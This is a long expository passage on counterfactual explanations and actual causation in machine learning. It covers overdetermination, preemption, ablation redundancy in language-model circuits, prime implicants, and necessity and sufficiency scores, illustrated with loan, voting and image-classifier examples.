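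The usual remedy, which Wachter and colleagues suggest, is to give people several different flips. This helps an applicant who can't raise their income but could save more. It reduces the lender's control over what people learn but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still has to choose which flips to include.

Offering more flips also reveals more of the model, another tension that Barocas and colleagues point out. If an applicant knows that the rule is a weighted sum and hears that either 5,000 more in savings or 25,000 more in income would bring them to the threshold, they can work out that the lender gives savings five times the weight of income.

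### Whether flips give causal understanding

Baron offers a qualified defence of flips, based on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. A flip that changes one feature meets this condition. If a flip changes several features, Baron treats them as a single variable, which is then a cause. Each feature in the group that isn't a cause by itself counts as "part of a cause". A flip therefore always provides some information about what caused the output.

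The guarantee holds for the group as a whole, but it can count irrelevant features as part of a cause. Changing savings and the unused deposit box together alters the decision, so by this definition the box is part of a cause. Baron's account needs the minimality condition that Halpern uses to exclude the sneeze. The problem is smaller in practice, because an exact nearest flip doesn't need to change the box.

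Baron does not think that flips give complete information. A search for the nearest flip can miss any feature that alters the decision only at more distant values, or only in combination with others. This may not matter to someone who wants practical advice, but an applicant who suspects that race influenced the decision and is considering a costly challenge needs to know that the explanation has left nothing out.

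Baron therefore recommends giving people two lists. The first contains every feature that caused the decision by itself and every group of features that caused it jointly, with a guarantee that the list is complete. The second contains flips chosen because they are practical. In Baron's example, a loan applicant called Sara learns that she would have got the loan if she had earned 4,000 more, had 4,000 more in savings, or been six years younger. Her age belongs only on the first list because she can't change it. Paying off her entire debt of 200,000 might also have changed the decision, but this too would be more useful as information about the program than as advice.

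The complete list would be hard to produce. A program with 20 features has more than a million possible groups of features, and each feature may have many values to try. Baron suggests putting the results in a searchable database so that nobody has to read them all, but leaves open whether computing them is feasible.

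## Causes that a flip test misses

A lender's program refuses anyone who has a past default or an unpaid tax bill, and one applicant has both. If someone removes either entry from the form, the program still refuses the applicant because of the other. Anyone who tested one entry at a time would conclude that neither had anything to do with the refusal.

If 1 stands for "yes", the program computes f = x₁ OR x₂, which is 1 (a refusal) if at least one input is 1. The applicant's input is (1, 1). Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that two causes operate at once and each is enough for the outcome.

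Averages do pick up both features. If a fair coin determines x₂, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 half of the time and makes no difference otherwise, so the average effect is ½. If fair coins determine both features, the program refuses three-quarters of applicants, so the average output is already ¾. Learning that one feature is 1 raises the average by only ¼, and learning the other then adds nothing, so each feature has a small Shapley value of ½ × ¼ + ½ × 0 = 1/8.

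A flip test also misses causes when three people vote on a proposal and all are in favour. Changing one vote leaves two in favour, so the proposal still passes, but changing any two votes reverses the result. If fair coins determine the votes, the first vote we learn raises the expected output from ½ to ¾, the second raises it to 1 and the third adds nothing. Each vote is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its Shapley value is (¼ + ¼ + 0)/3 = 1/6.

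| | OR at (1, 1) | Majority at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing one feature | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal flips | both features | any two votes |
| Average effect of each feature | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of each feature | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Causes by the but-for test | none | none |
| Causes by the Halpern-Pearl definition | the pair | each of the three pairs |
| Causes by Beckers's definition | each feature | each vote |
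| Degree of responsibility of each feature | ½ | ½ |

### What the definitions conclude

The but-for test, applied to one feature at a time, finds no cause. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, when inputs are independent, a cause is a minimal set of features whose change flips the output, so in the OR example the pair is the cause and each feature is only part of it. Beckers instead counts a fact as a cause if it belongs to a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome. The default and the tax bill are each enough to guarantee a refusal, so each is a cause. In the vote, any two votes in favour guarantee the result, so every vote is a cause.

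The applicant needs the Halpern-Pearl answer, because paying only the tax bill won't help. An auditor checking whether the lender treats a default as enough reason to refuse needs Beckers's answer.

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) states that counterfactual explanations use but-for reasoning and therefore miss overdetermination, where either of two features is enough to produce the output. For independent inputs, this is true only of searches that change one feature at a time. A search that can change several at once will find both features.

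The definitions don't distinguish a cause that nearly made the difference from one that was far from doing so. Chockler and Halpern introduced the degree of responsibility in 2004 to measure this, as described in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026). It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the cause. In the OR example, x₂ has to change first, so x₁ has a responsibility of 1/2. If 11 people vote unanimously, five others have to switch sides before one person's vote decides the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a vote of 6 to 5, every voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) uses responsibility to score a classifier's inputs,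 with 0 for any value that is not an actual cause.

Causes of unequal strength are harder to classify. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her dose alone would have saved Bob, so only Julie is a cause under Halpern's definition. But if the model allows Julie only a half or a full dose, Bob would have survived only if both women had given less. Jane is then part of a cause, although both women acted exactly as before. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options, and prefers to count every contribution as a cause. Similarly, whether one entry on a form counts as a cause of a program's output can depend on which values the form allows for another entry.

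### The number of sets to test

An analyst who can't rule out overdetermination has to test sets of features as well as single ones, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature.

| Features | Pairs | Sets of three | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,575 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 1,073,741,823 |

Testing only small sets of inputs can miss every flip. If 21 people vote unanimously under majority rule, the smallest flip changes 11 votes, so an analyst could test all 1,048,575 sets of up to ten voters without finding one. A single minimal flip is easy to find here by changing all 21 votes, then restoring them one at a time as long as the result stays reversed. But a complete list would have to include all 352,716 minimal flips.

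### Preemption

In preemption, one cause produces the outcome while another stands by to produce it if the first fails. Beckers's two biased interviewers are a case of this, with these equations:

- first interviewer rejects := applicant is religious
- second interviewer rejects := applicant is not religious
- hired := neither interviewer rejects

| | First interviewer rejects | Second interviewer rejects | Hired |
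|---|---|---|---|
| Religious applicant (actual case) | yes | no | no |
| Same applicant, not religious | no | yes | no |
| Not religious, second interviewer's verdict held fixed | no | no | yes |

The second row is the ordinary flip test, and the third is the test that shows religion is a cause. Beckers's own definition, like Halpern's, counts religion as a cause here, because being religious guarantees a rejection as long as nobody interferes with the first interviewer's verdict.

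Beckers concludes that fairness tests should check more than whether the outcome depends on a protected attribute. He proposes calling a model fair if the attribute is never an actual cause of an outcome through pathways judged unfair. By this standard the hiring process is unfair, even though every applicant gets the same result.

The third row is meant to isolate the route by which this applicant was turned down. The second interviewer played no part in that, so it isn't a problem that the row describes something that can't happen under the equations, where the second interviewer rejects everyone who isn't religious.

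A more serious limitation is that no test that only changes inputs and observes outputs can distinguish the two interviewers from a program that refuses everybody. The program produces the same outputs as the interviewers, though religion causes nothing in it.

Urbaniak and colleagues give an example in which the intermediate step is a check that never took place. The Old Boys' Club Bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused. The bank would still refuse her if she were a man, because she would fail the credit check, or if she had good credit, because it would not check. The but-for test therefore finds no cause. But if we change only her gender and hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, she gets the loan, so gender is an actual cause of the refusal and credit is not.

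This verdict depends on how we describe the bank. Suppose the model contains a variable for passing a credit check instead of failing one, with these equations:

- passed := male and good credit
- loan := passed

The bank makes the same decisions, but holding "passed" at its actual value of "no" now blocks the loan. Changing gender alone no longer gets the loan approved, whatever is held fixed, and under the Halpern-Pearl definition the cause is gender and credit together. An auditor who holds a fact fixed therefore has to justify treating it as a separate step in the decision.

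Urbaniak and colleagues also propose a score that averages over many choices of what to hold fixed, whereas the Halpern-Pearl definition requires only one choice that reveals a cause. The score ranks Alice's gender above her credit, but the ranking reverses when no facts are held fixed. They can estimate the score by random sampling instead of searching exhaustively, but sampling can miss a cause that only a rare combination of fixed facts would reveal.

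### The flip that nobody reports

A lender can also hide a cause that a simple test would find. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) describes a bank that tells a woman who earns €50,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got it with her actual income if she had been a man.

Each change alone would flip the decision here, so testing gender would immediately reveal the discrimination. The applicant can't run that test, and the explanation gives her no reason to think she should. Asher and colleagues call a decision overdetermined when it has at least two minimal flips of this kind. The word has a different meaning in the OR example, where neither feature can flip the output alone. Whenever a decision is overdetermined in their sense, the program's owner can conceal a bias by choosing which flip to report,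 as Baron's dishonest bank does.

They therefore require an explanation to be true, to correct whatever the person had wrong or didn't know about the decision, and to reveal any prejudicial factor that affected the person. The bank would have to tell the woman that a man with her salary would have got the loan. Somebody still has to decide which factors count as prejudicial and check for them, so the rule works best when a regulator or court names those factors in advance.

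### Redundancy inside networks

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often use a version of the flip test called ablation. They remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activity to zero or its average, and measure how much the output changes. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that ablation systematically misses redundant components.

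Suppose two units each activate a third. The third unit's activity is 0.98 when both are on, 0.95 when only one is on and 0.05 when neither is. Removing either unit alone lowers the activity by 0.03, which a researcher would probably dismiss. Removing both lowers it by 0.93.

Networks also contain backups, components that do little until another one fails. Mueller treats these as preemption and expects ablation to find the active component but miss the backup. However, if the backup compensates fully, removing the active component doesn't change the output, so the test misses both.

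Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even when there are many to search, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The omissions would then bias the overall account of the network. He also considers the reply that effects in networks are a matter of degree, so even a redundant component should have some effect. But researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, which again treats each component as either having an effect or not.

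He recommends testing sets of components, using a search that builds them up step by step because testing every set would take too long. He also recommends switching on components that are normally off to see whether the behaviour appears. In the OR example, switching x₁ off at (1, 1) changes nothing, but switching it on at (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1.

Adding or removing one component at a time can miss causes. In the three-vote majority, removing one vote from (1, 1, 1) doesn't change the outcome, and neither does adding one to (0, 0, 0). To show that the votes matter, a test has to change two votes at once or start from a divided vote.

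Mueller concedes that the problem may be smaller in practice. When he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of the same effect in a network often add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

### Chains of dependence

Mueller's other concern is that dependence doesn't always carry through a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

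The boulder both endangers the hiker and makes the hiker duck, and these two effects on survival cancel out. The two interviewers cancel out in much the same way, yet religion is an actual cause and the boulder isn't. We can see the difference by holding the intermediate step fixed. A non-religious applicant gets the job if the second interviewer still doesn't object, while a hiker who ducks survives with or without a boulder. Beckers likewise concludes that when a fire sets off the sprinklers that put it out, the fire is not a cause of the building's survival.

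Halpern gives conditions under which C depends on A if B depends on A and C depends on B. For example, this holds when every path from A to C passes through B and A can bring about every value of B. Mueller thinks single units in a network will rarely meet such conditions, because many other units influence each unit and many paths bypass it.

This matters for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a task. If researchers keep only components that affect the final output, they can miss the steps that produce an important intermediate result. Mueller re-examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The original circuit contained a component that promotes the next number, but no components that feed into it. When he measured effects on that component instead of on the output, he found a chain of earlier components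 that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

Mueller also found components that respond to numbers in a certain citation format, which may reflect the test texts more than the general ability. Keeping every local dependence would make a circuit too large to understand, so he suggests keeping only some of them. He also suggests testing on more varied texts and reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects.

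### Later evidence from language models

Research since 2024 has provided stronger evidence of redundancy in language models. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of connection and shows which kinds each test can detect.

| Connection | Remove one input from the working model | Restore one input to a disrupted model |
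|---|---|---|
| AND (all inputs needed) | detects it | misses it |
| OR (any input enough) | misses it | detects it |
| ADDER (contributions add up) | detects it | detects it |

Most methods for finding circuits only remove components, so they find OR connections partly or not at all. Testing the effects of both removing and restoring components, then comparing the results, distinguishes OR, AND and additive connections. In the language models studied, OR connections typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND connections linked different functions that were all necessary. The models also had the additive connections that Mueller expected.

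In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how easily tests miss such backups. They used a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help the model answer "Mary". The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one is 2.57 on its internal scale, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

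The method measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The score below is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Remove one head from the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best other method that uses only the intact model | 0.67 |
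| Compare effects with and without the main heads | 0.94 |

Removing three other heads did similar damage, but the score fell to 0.40, so the method doesn't just respond to disruption. It requires already knowing the main components, so it suits preemption but helps less when two equally active components hide each other's effects and neither has been found.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) challenges the idea that these heads are dormant. It finds that seven heads in the same circuit already oppose other components in the intact model. If so, removing a main head would also reduce the opposition to it, and the output would recover without any backup head becoming active. Either way, the effect of removing one head is a poor measure of its contribution. Researchers still disagree about how often the other heads were dormant before the removal and how often they were already active.

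*Representation in large language models* (2025) calls redundancy ubiquitous in neural networks but defends intervention methods, since every science that intervenes on complex systems has the same problem, including research that stimulates parts of the brain. Researchers can at least rerun a neural network on the same case without limit, which makes it possible to test sets of causes.

### Finding every actual cause

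A computer can now find all the actual causes of a small model's prediction. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a search method that works on networks whose inputs influence one another. The method requires yes-or-no inputs and a known causal model of how they are related.

In one example, a network classifies a loan applicant as high risk, with a score of 0.66 against a threshold of 0.5. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Changing expenses to low reduces the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Changing only the cash flow doesn't change the classification, because the causal model then switches unsecured exposure on for this applicant, which keeps the score high. If the cash flow changes but exposure stays at its actual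 value, the score falls below 0.5, so negative cash flow is also a cause.

A full search has to consider three roles for every variable: it can be part of the candidate cause, stay at its actual value, or respond as the causal model says. With 28 variables, this gives about 3²⁸, or 23 trillion, combinations. The algorithm avoids checking most of them one by one:

1. It takes candidate causes in order of size and skips any that contain a cause it has already found.
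2. For each candidate, it leaves the roles of the other variables open and calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every choice of roles.
3. If the whole range leaves the prediction unchanged, it discards all those combinations together. If the whole range changes the prediction, it has found a cause.
4. If the range includes both results, it picks one variable, considers separately the cases where that variable stays fixed and where it responds, and calculates new ranges.

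For the guarantor, for instance, the first range runs from 0.35 to 0.83, which is inconclusive because it includes values on both sides of 0.5. After the algorithm splits the cases by unsecured exposure, both ranges lie above 0.5, so the lack of a guarantor is not a cause by itself. Strobel and colleagues prove that the search finds every minimal cause and, for each one, the smallest set of variables to hold fixed.

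They also calculate a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of variables held fixed. High expenses get 1 and negative cash flow gets ½. The 2004 measure instead counts the other variables that have to change. The pair in the OR example needs nothing held fixed, so it would get 1 under their measure.

On artificial test cases, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 variables within three minutes, and the median run with 28 variables took 34.5 seconds. A third of runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. Checking every combination became too slow beyond 20 variables. Larger models were feasible only if the search left out large causes.

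Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7 percent had more than one minimal cause, 13 percent had exactly one and 18.3 percent had none. Only 52 of the 10,885 causes consisted of a single variable, and about 40 percent involved more than eight. In these runs, a report of one flip would usually have left out other causes. The causal models were randomly generated, so these proportions don't show how common such causes are in real decisions.

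The researchers also applied the method to SNAP, the US food-assistance program. They trained a network to flag households whose benefits officials may have decided wrongly, using 20 yes-or-no features. Legal rules determine ten of these from the other ten. For example, "elderly or disabled member" depends on the separate features for elderly and disabled members. Across the 11 distinct profiles that the network flagged, the search took a median of 4.6 seconds and found a median of 23 causes per profile.

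Treating all 20 features as independent raised the median to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found this way, 14.9 percent were labeled "spurious" because the change no longer removed the flag once the computer recalculated the entries that depend on it. Another 14.8 percent exactly matched a cause from the search that respected the rules.

These changes are "spurious" only as claims about what would happen if a household's circumstances changed and the rules applied as usual. They correctly describe the program, because entering them in the network and leaving all other entries alone does remove the flag. They also satisfy the second condition of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which allows the dependent entries to stay at their actual values, just as it allows the second interviewer's verdict to stay fixed.

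The case study has other limits, most of which Strobel and colleagues point out. Their causal model simplifies the legal rules, and some of the causes it returns include a derived entry such as "eligible", which nobody can change directly. The network was right 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.3 percent for always giving the more common answer. A complete list of causes explains why this network flagged a household but is weak evidence about why officials make mistakes.

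## Necessity and sufficiency as standards for an explanation

Suppose another applicant in the loan story earns 250,000 and started with a deposit of 50,000. Savings are 0.3 × 250,000 + 50,000 = 125,000, so the score is 250,000 + 625,000 = 875,000 and the lender approves the loan. The income alone guarantees approval, because even with no savings the score would be 250,000, which is above the threshold of 225,000. Yet setting income to 0 in a flip test does not change the decision, because the same deposit would leave savings of 50,000 and a score of 250,000, which is still enough.

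A flip is evidence that certain feature values were necessary for the output, because changing them changed the output. It does not show which values would have been sufficient to guarantee that output.

Beckers, who gives this example, notes that sufficiency matters to an applicant considering a new job who wants to know whether they could also spend their savings. They could with an income of 250,000 but not with 200,000. Beckers therefore says that an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause of the approval, although no change of income would have reversed it.

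### Weak, strong and direct sufficiency

A safety deposit box predicts approval without producing it. To exclude such cases, Beckers defines sufficiency by what happens when someone sets the facts from outside:

- Facts are weakly sufficient if setting them produces the outcome as long as nobody intervenes on anything else.
- Facts are directly sufficient if setting them produces the outcome whatever values the other variables take.
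- Facts are strongly sufficient if setting them produces the outcome whatever the other variables do, provided that nobody interferes with a named group of variables. This group carries the influence of the facts to the outcome, so the facts must also fix the values of everything in it.

| Facts | Weakly sufficient for a loan | Strongly sufficient | Directly sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety deposit box | no | no | no |
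| Income of 50,000 and deposit of 25,000 | yes | yes, if nobody interferes with savings | no |
| Savings of 45,001 | yes | yes | yes |
| Income of 250,000 | yes | yes | yes |

In the second row, savings are 15,000 + 25,000 = 40,000 and the score is 250,000. If the applicant spends 20,000 of that, the score falls to 150,000 and the lender refuses the loan. Direct sufficiency prevents such unexpected refusals but also excludes useful advice. Beckers prefers strong sufficiency because, as with flips, the explanation then specifies what the applicant has to leave alone.

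Beckers proves that all three kinds coincide when inputs are causally independent, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between them when the inputs are entries on a form.

### Prime implicants and anchors

In logic, a "prime implicant" is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. For the lender who refuses anyone with a past default or an unpaid tax bill, either entry alone is a prime implicant of a refusal. In the three-person vote, any two votes in favour form one. For the refused applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, the only prime implicant contains both entries, because a large enough increase in either would get the applicant the loan.

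Every flip has to change at least one feature in every prime implicant, because the values in any implicant left intact would still guarantee the output. So the applicant with a default and a tax bill has to clear both to flip the decision.

Requiring a complete guarantee is often too strict, so Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors in 2018. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the output stays the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that this probability is the anchor's precision, and that its coverage is the share of cases that meet the conditions. The method searches for the anchor with the greatest coverage among those that are precise enough.

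Precision depends on how the analyst fills in the other features. Among real applicants with a deposit box, the approval rate is 100 percent, so Beckers uses the box as an example of an anchor that gives bad advice. But if the analyst adds a box to randomly chosen applications and leaves savings alone, the approval rate doesn't change. This is again the choice between conditional and marginal sampling, and a reported precision means little unless the analyst states which was used.

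### Halpern's definition of explanation

Halpern's definition requires both necessity and sufficiency. It is also relative to a set of contexts, the situations under consideration. For an image classifier, each context is a possible image. As Chockler and Halpern set it out, the facts X = x explain an outcome if they meet four conditions:

1. In every context in the set where the facts and the outcome are both true, at least one of the facts belongs to an actual cause of the outcome, possibly together with facts outside X. (This is the necessity clause.)
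2. In every context in the set, setting X to x produces the outcome. (This is the sufficiency clause.)
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.
4. The facts and the outcome are both true in at least one context in the set.

For example, three people can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. Anna's vote explains the victory because it guarantees the result and, whenever she votes, her vote is part of an actual cause made up of all the votes cast.

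In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) apply a stricter version, in which the explanation itself has to contain a whole actual cause. If all three people vote, the only actual cause is the three votes together, so Anna's vote no longer qualifies as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern find this unreasonable. A classifier might recognise a cat from its ears and nose, or from its tail and hind paws, and they accept either pair as an explanation, while the stricter version would accept only the two pairs together.

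#### When sufficiency is enough

Chockler and Halpern prove that the necessity clause is often redundant. Their theorem applies if the inputs are causally independent, can take every combination of values, and include everything the output directly depends on. At least one combination must also give a different output.

The proof uses the relationship between flips and prime implicants. In a case where the facts hold, a smallest set of inputs whose change alters the output is an actual cause. This set must include at least one of the facts in the explanation, because otherwise those facts would still guarantee the original output. At least one fact is therefore part of an actual cause, as the necessity clause requires.

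The argument can fail when inputs influence one another. Suppose a switch B turns on a lamp A, and an alarm sounds if either is on. When both are on, the lamp alone is enough to sound the alarm. But turning off B also turns off the lamp and silences the alarm, so B is an actual cause by itself and the lamp isn't part of any minimal cause.

#### Rare events and absences

Few facts meet Halpern's conditions in every context, so he also defines partial explanations, with two probabilities. The first, α, is the probability that the necessity clause holds, given that the facts and the outcome are true. The second, β, is the probability that setting the facts produces the outcome.

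Rare events can make poor explanations score well. Suppose a classifier detects brain tumours in one of every 1,000 scans from the general population. A single pixel value doesn't explain why a doctor should believe a patient is healthy, but almost any pixel value has a β of about 0.999 for the output "no tumour", because nearly every scan gets that output. Its α can also be high, because changing the pixel along with some others would usually produce the output "tumour".

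Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but change the contexts it applies to. They take the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and require α and β to be very close to 1. An explanation of "no tumour" then has to include pixels from all the likely sites. Another option is to consider only images in which everything outside the suspicious regions is blank. Knowledge of the subject can shorten the explanation further. If doctors know the minimum size of a tumour, a grid of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that is enough to rule one out.

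This solution is sensible, but it makes the choice of contexts as important as the choice of a baseline. The same pixels can explain a result for one group of patients but not for another, so anyone who reports such an explanation should also state the contexts.

### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and colleagues use an example with three yes-or-no features. The program returns 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, which happens only when x₁ and at least one of the other features are 1. If all eight inputs are equally likely, we can calculate simple versions of α and β for the value 1. Here α is how often changing the feature alone would flip an output of 1.

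| Feature | Necessity (α) | Sufficiency (β) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | ¾ |
| x₂ | ½ | ½ |
| x₃ | ½ | ½ |

Setting x₁ to 0 always removes an output of 1, but setting it to 1 produces that output only three-quarters of the time.

For larger models, Mothilal and colleagues estimate the scores with a program that searches for flips. To measure a feature's necessity, they let the search change only that feature and count how often it succeeds. To measure sufficiency, they keep the feature fixed, let the search change everything else, and record how far the success rate falls. They use two search methods, one from Wachter and colleagues and the other DiCE, which looks for several different flips. They test the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest for 200 cases from each of three datasets on income and credit.

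On the German credit data, none of the three highest-ranked features had a necessity above 50 percent, and their necessity was often below 30 percent. Sufficiency was close to 0 there and on the income data. The LendingClub data were different because they include a loan grade that already summarises the applicant's risk. LIME ranked the grade first in 98 percent of cases and SHAP in 73 percent. Changing LIME's top feature nearly always produced a flip when the search had to find only one, but the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20 percent in the DiCE searches.

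They also ranked features by how often flips changed them. On the German data, the correlation between DiCE's ranking scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two in 98 percent of cases. In a hospital dataset with more than 200 features, DiCE gave the most importance to triage information, LIME to the patient's main complaint and SHAP to demographic features.

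These results show that people shouldn't read "most important" in LIME or SHAP as "enough to produce the decision" or "enough to change it". In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024) likewise found that many common methods don't reliably identify necessary or sufficient features. The results don't show that LIME and SHAP calculated anything wrongly. The sufficiency test is very demanding, because one successful flip among all the other features counts against the feature being tested. In a model that adds up 20 features, we would expect few single features to pass.

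#### Two meanings of a necessity score

Galhotra and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, build on Pearl's probabilities of causation. To compare the values x and x′ of a feature, they use two counterfactual questions:

- Necessity: among people with x who got the outcome, how many would not have got it with x′?
- Sufficiency: among people with x′ who didn't get the outcome, how many would have got it with x?

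The four applicants have savings of 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000. With an income of 200,000, all four get a loan, and two of them would lose it at 100,000, so the higher income has a necessity of ½. With an income of 100,000, two are refused, and both would get the loan at 200,000, so the higher income has a sufficiency of 1. A third score combines necessity and sufficiency by giving the share of people who would get the loan at the higher income but not at the lower one, which is ½ here.

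Galhotra and colleagues calculate such scores for single cases and whole populations, and give conditions under which historical data are enough to estimate or bound them. However, the scores don't distinguish between different ways of reaching a decision. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that, at the bank that checks only men's credit, Pearl's measures give comparable scores to Alice's gender and her credit, although the bank never looked at her credit.

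Watson and colleagues instead define a factor's sufficiency as the probability of the output given the factor, and its necessity as the probability of the factor given the output. They compare these to the precision and recall of a test. In the bank's records, the deposit box has a sufficiency of 1, but its necessity is low if most successful applicants have no box. In Pearl's sense, the box has a sufficiency of 0, because giving a refused applicant a box never changes the decision.

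Galhotra and colleagues call non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency incorrect and misleading. Watson and colleagues reply that such uses are common and that their framework can represent causal versions too. The deposit box example suggests that both causal and non-causal scores are useful, but that nobody should give advice based on non-causal scores.

Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, lists every minimal set of conditions whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold. It then calculates what share of the routes to the output the list covers. LENS met a 90 percent threshold in each of 100 cases from the German credit dataset, while the anchors method missed it in 14. This failure rate is not far from the 10 percent that the anchors method allows by default.

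Sometimes the same features are both necessary and sufficient. A language model trained on film reviews wrongly classified the phrase "read book forget movie" as positive. In an analysis with LENS, "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for this result, and replacing any one of them with "plate" changed the classification to negative.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete parts of an image

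For image classifiers, researchers usually test sufficiency by masking. They keep some of the pixels, replace the rest with a fixed value such as black, and check whether the label stays the same. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called ReX that finds small sufficient sets this way. It divides an image into four random parts, tests combinations of them, and subdivides the parts that matter. After repeating this with different starting divisions, it ranks the pixels and adds them to a blank image in that order until the original label returns.

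The resulting sets averaged 3 to 5 percent of the image, and an image can have more than one. In a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person, the rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus". The front tyre alone was not, but it was enough together with a very small piece of the rear tyre.

Being sufficient against a blank background is a much weaker condition than being a prime implicant. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a small set of pixels that a network labels "ladybug" on its own. Adding at most 20 pixels from the same photograph changes the label to a young newt, although the network labels the whole photograph a ladybug. They prove that sufficient sets are the same as prime implicants if the label must stay the same however the other pixels are filled in.

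The paper defines a set of pixels as necessary if masking it changes the label, and as complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. A complete set can still give a different confidence from the whole image, so the paper also defines "1-complete" sets, which reproduce the original confidence. The table shows average set sizes across three networks and three image collections, using pixel rankings from two tools.

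| Pixel ranking | Sufficient set | 1-complete set |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | about 4% of the image | about 53% |
| LIME | about 14% | about 54% |

The columns differ widely because very few pixels can be enough to produce a label with low confidence. For one photograph of a washbasin, the network's confidence was 0.6 on the whole image but only 0.04 on the sufficient set. A complete set raised it to about 0.76, and reproducing the original 0.6 required 82 percent of the image.

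Masking a complete set can also reveal what distinguishes two labels. When Kelly and Chockler masked the complete set for a colobus monkey, mainly its muzzle, the network labelled the rest of the image as a guenon, another kind of monkey. They don't claim that people will find these sets easy to interpret. The sets' sizes depend on the masking value, here 0, and a mostly black image is unlike the photographs the networks learned from.

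### Five types of counterfactual explanation

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* classifies methods by which of nine formal requirements they meet. One requirement is that every case has an explanation, and another is that an explanation mentions only values the case already has. The paper proves that some requirements are incompatible and that the rest lead to five types of explanation.

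It defines a "necessary reason" as a set of present values whose removal would change the decision, and a "sufficient reason" as a set of values whose presence would change it. A sufficient reason is therefore sufficient for a different output, not for the actual one.

The paper's example is a program that recommends an outing for a friend. It recommends the beach if the weather is hot. It recommends the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if the weather is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it recommends the cinema.

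| Type | Meaning | Example | Always exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Every case with this decision has these values | Hot weather, for the beach | no |
| Local necessary | Any change to these values of the case changes its decision | Mild weather, for a climber sent to the mountains | no |
| Global sufficient | No case with these values gets this decision | Hot weather, against the mountains | yes |
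| Sceptical sufficient | As above, and all the values are new to the case | Hot weather, for a climber on a mild day | no |
| Credulous sufficient | Giving the case these new values changes its decision | Skiing, for a reader on a freezing day | yes |

Ordinary flips are credulous sufficient reasons, which apply only to the case in question. For example, being a skier changes the reader's destination from the cinema to the mountains on a freezing day, but not on a mild day, when a skier goes to the cinema too.

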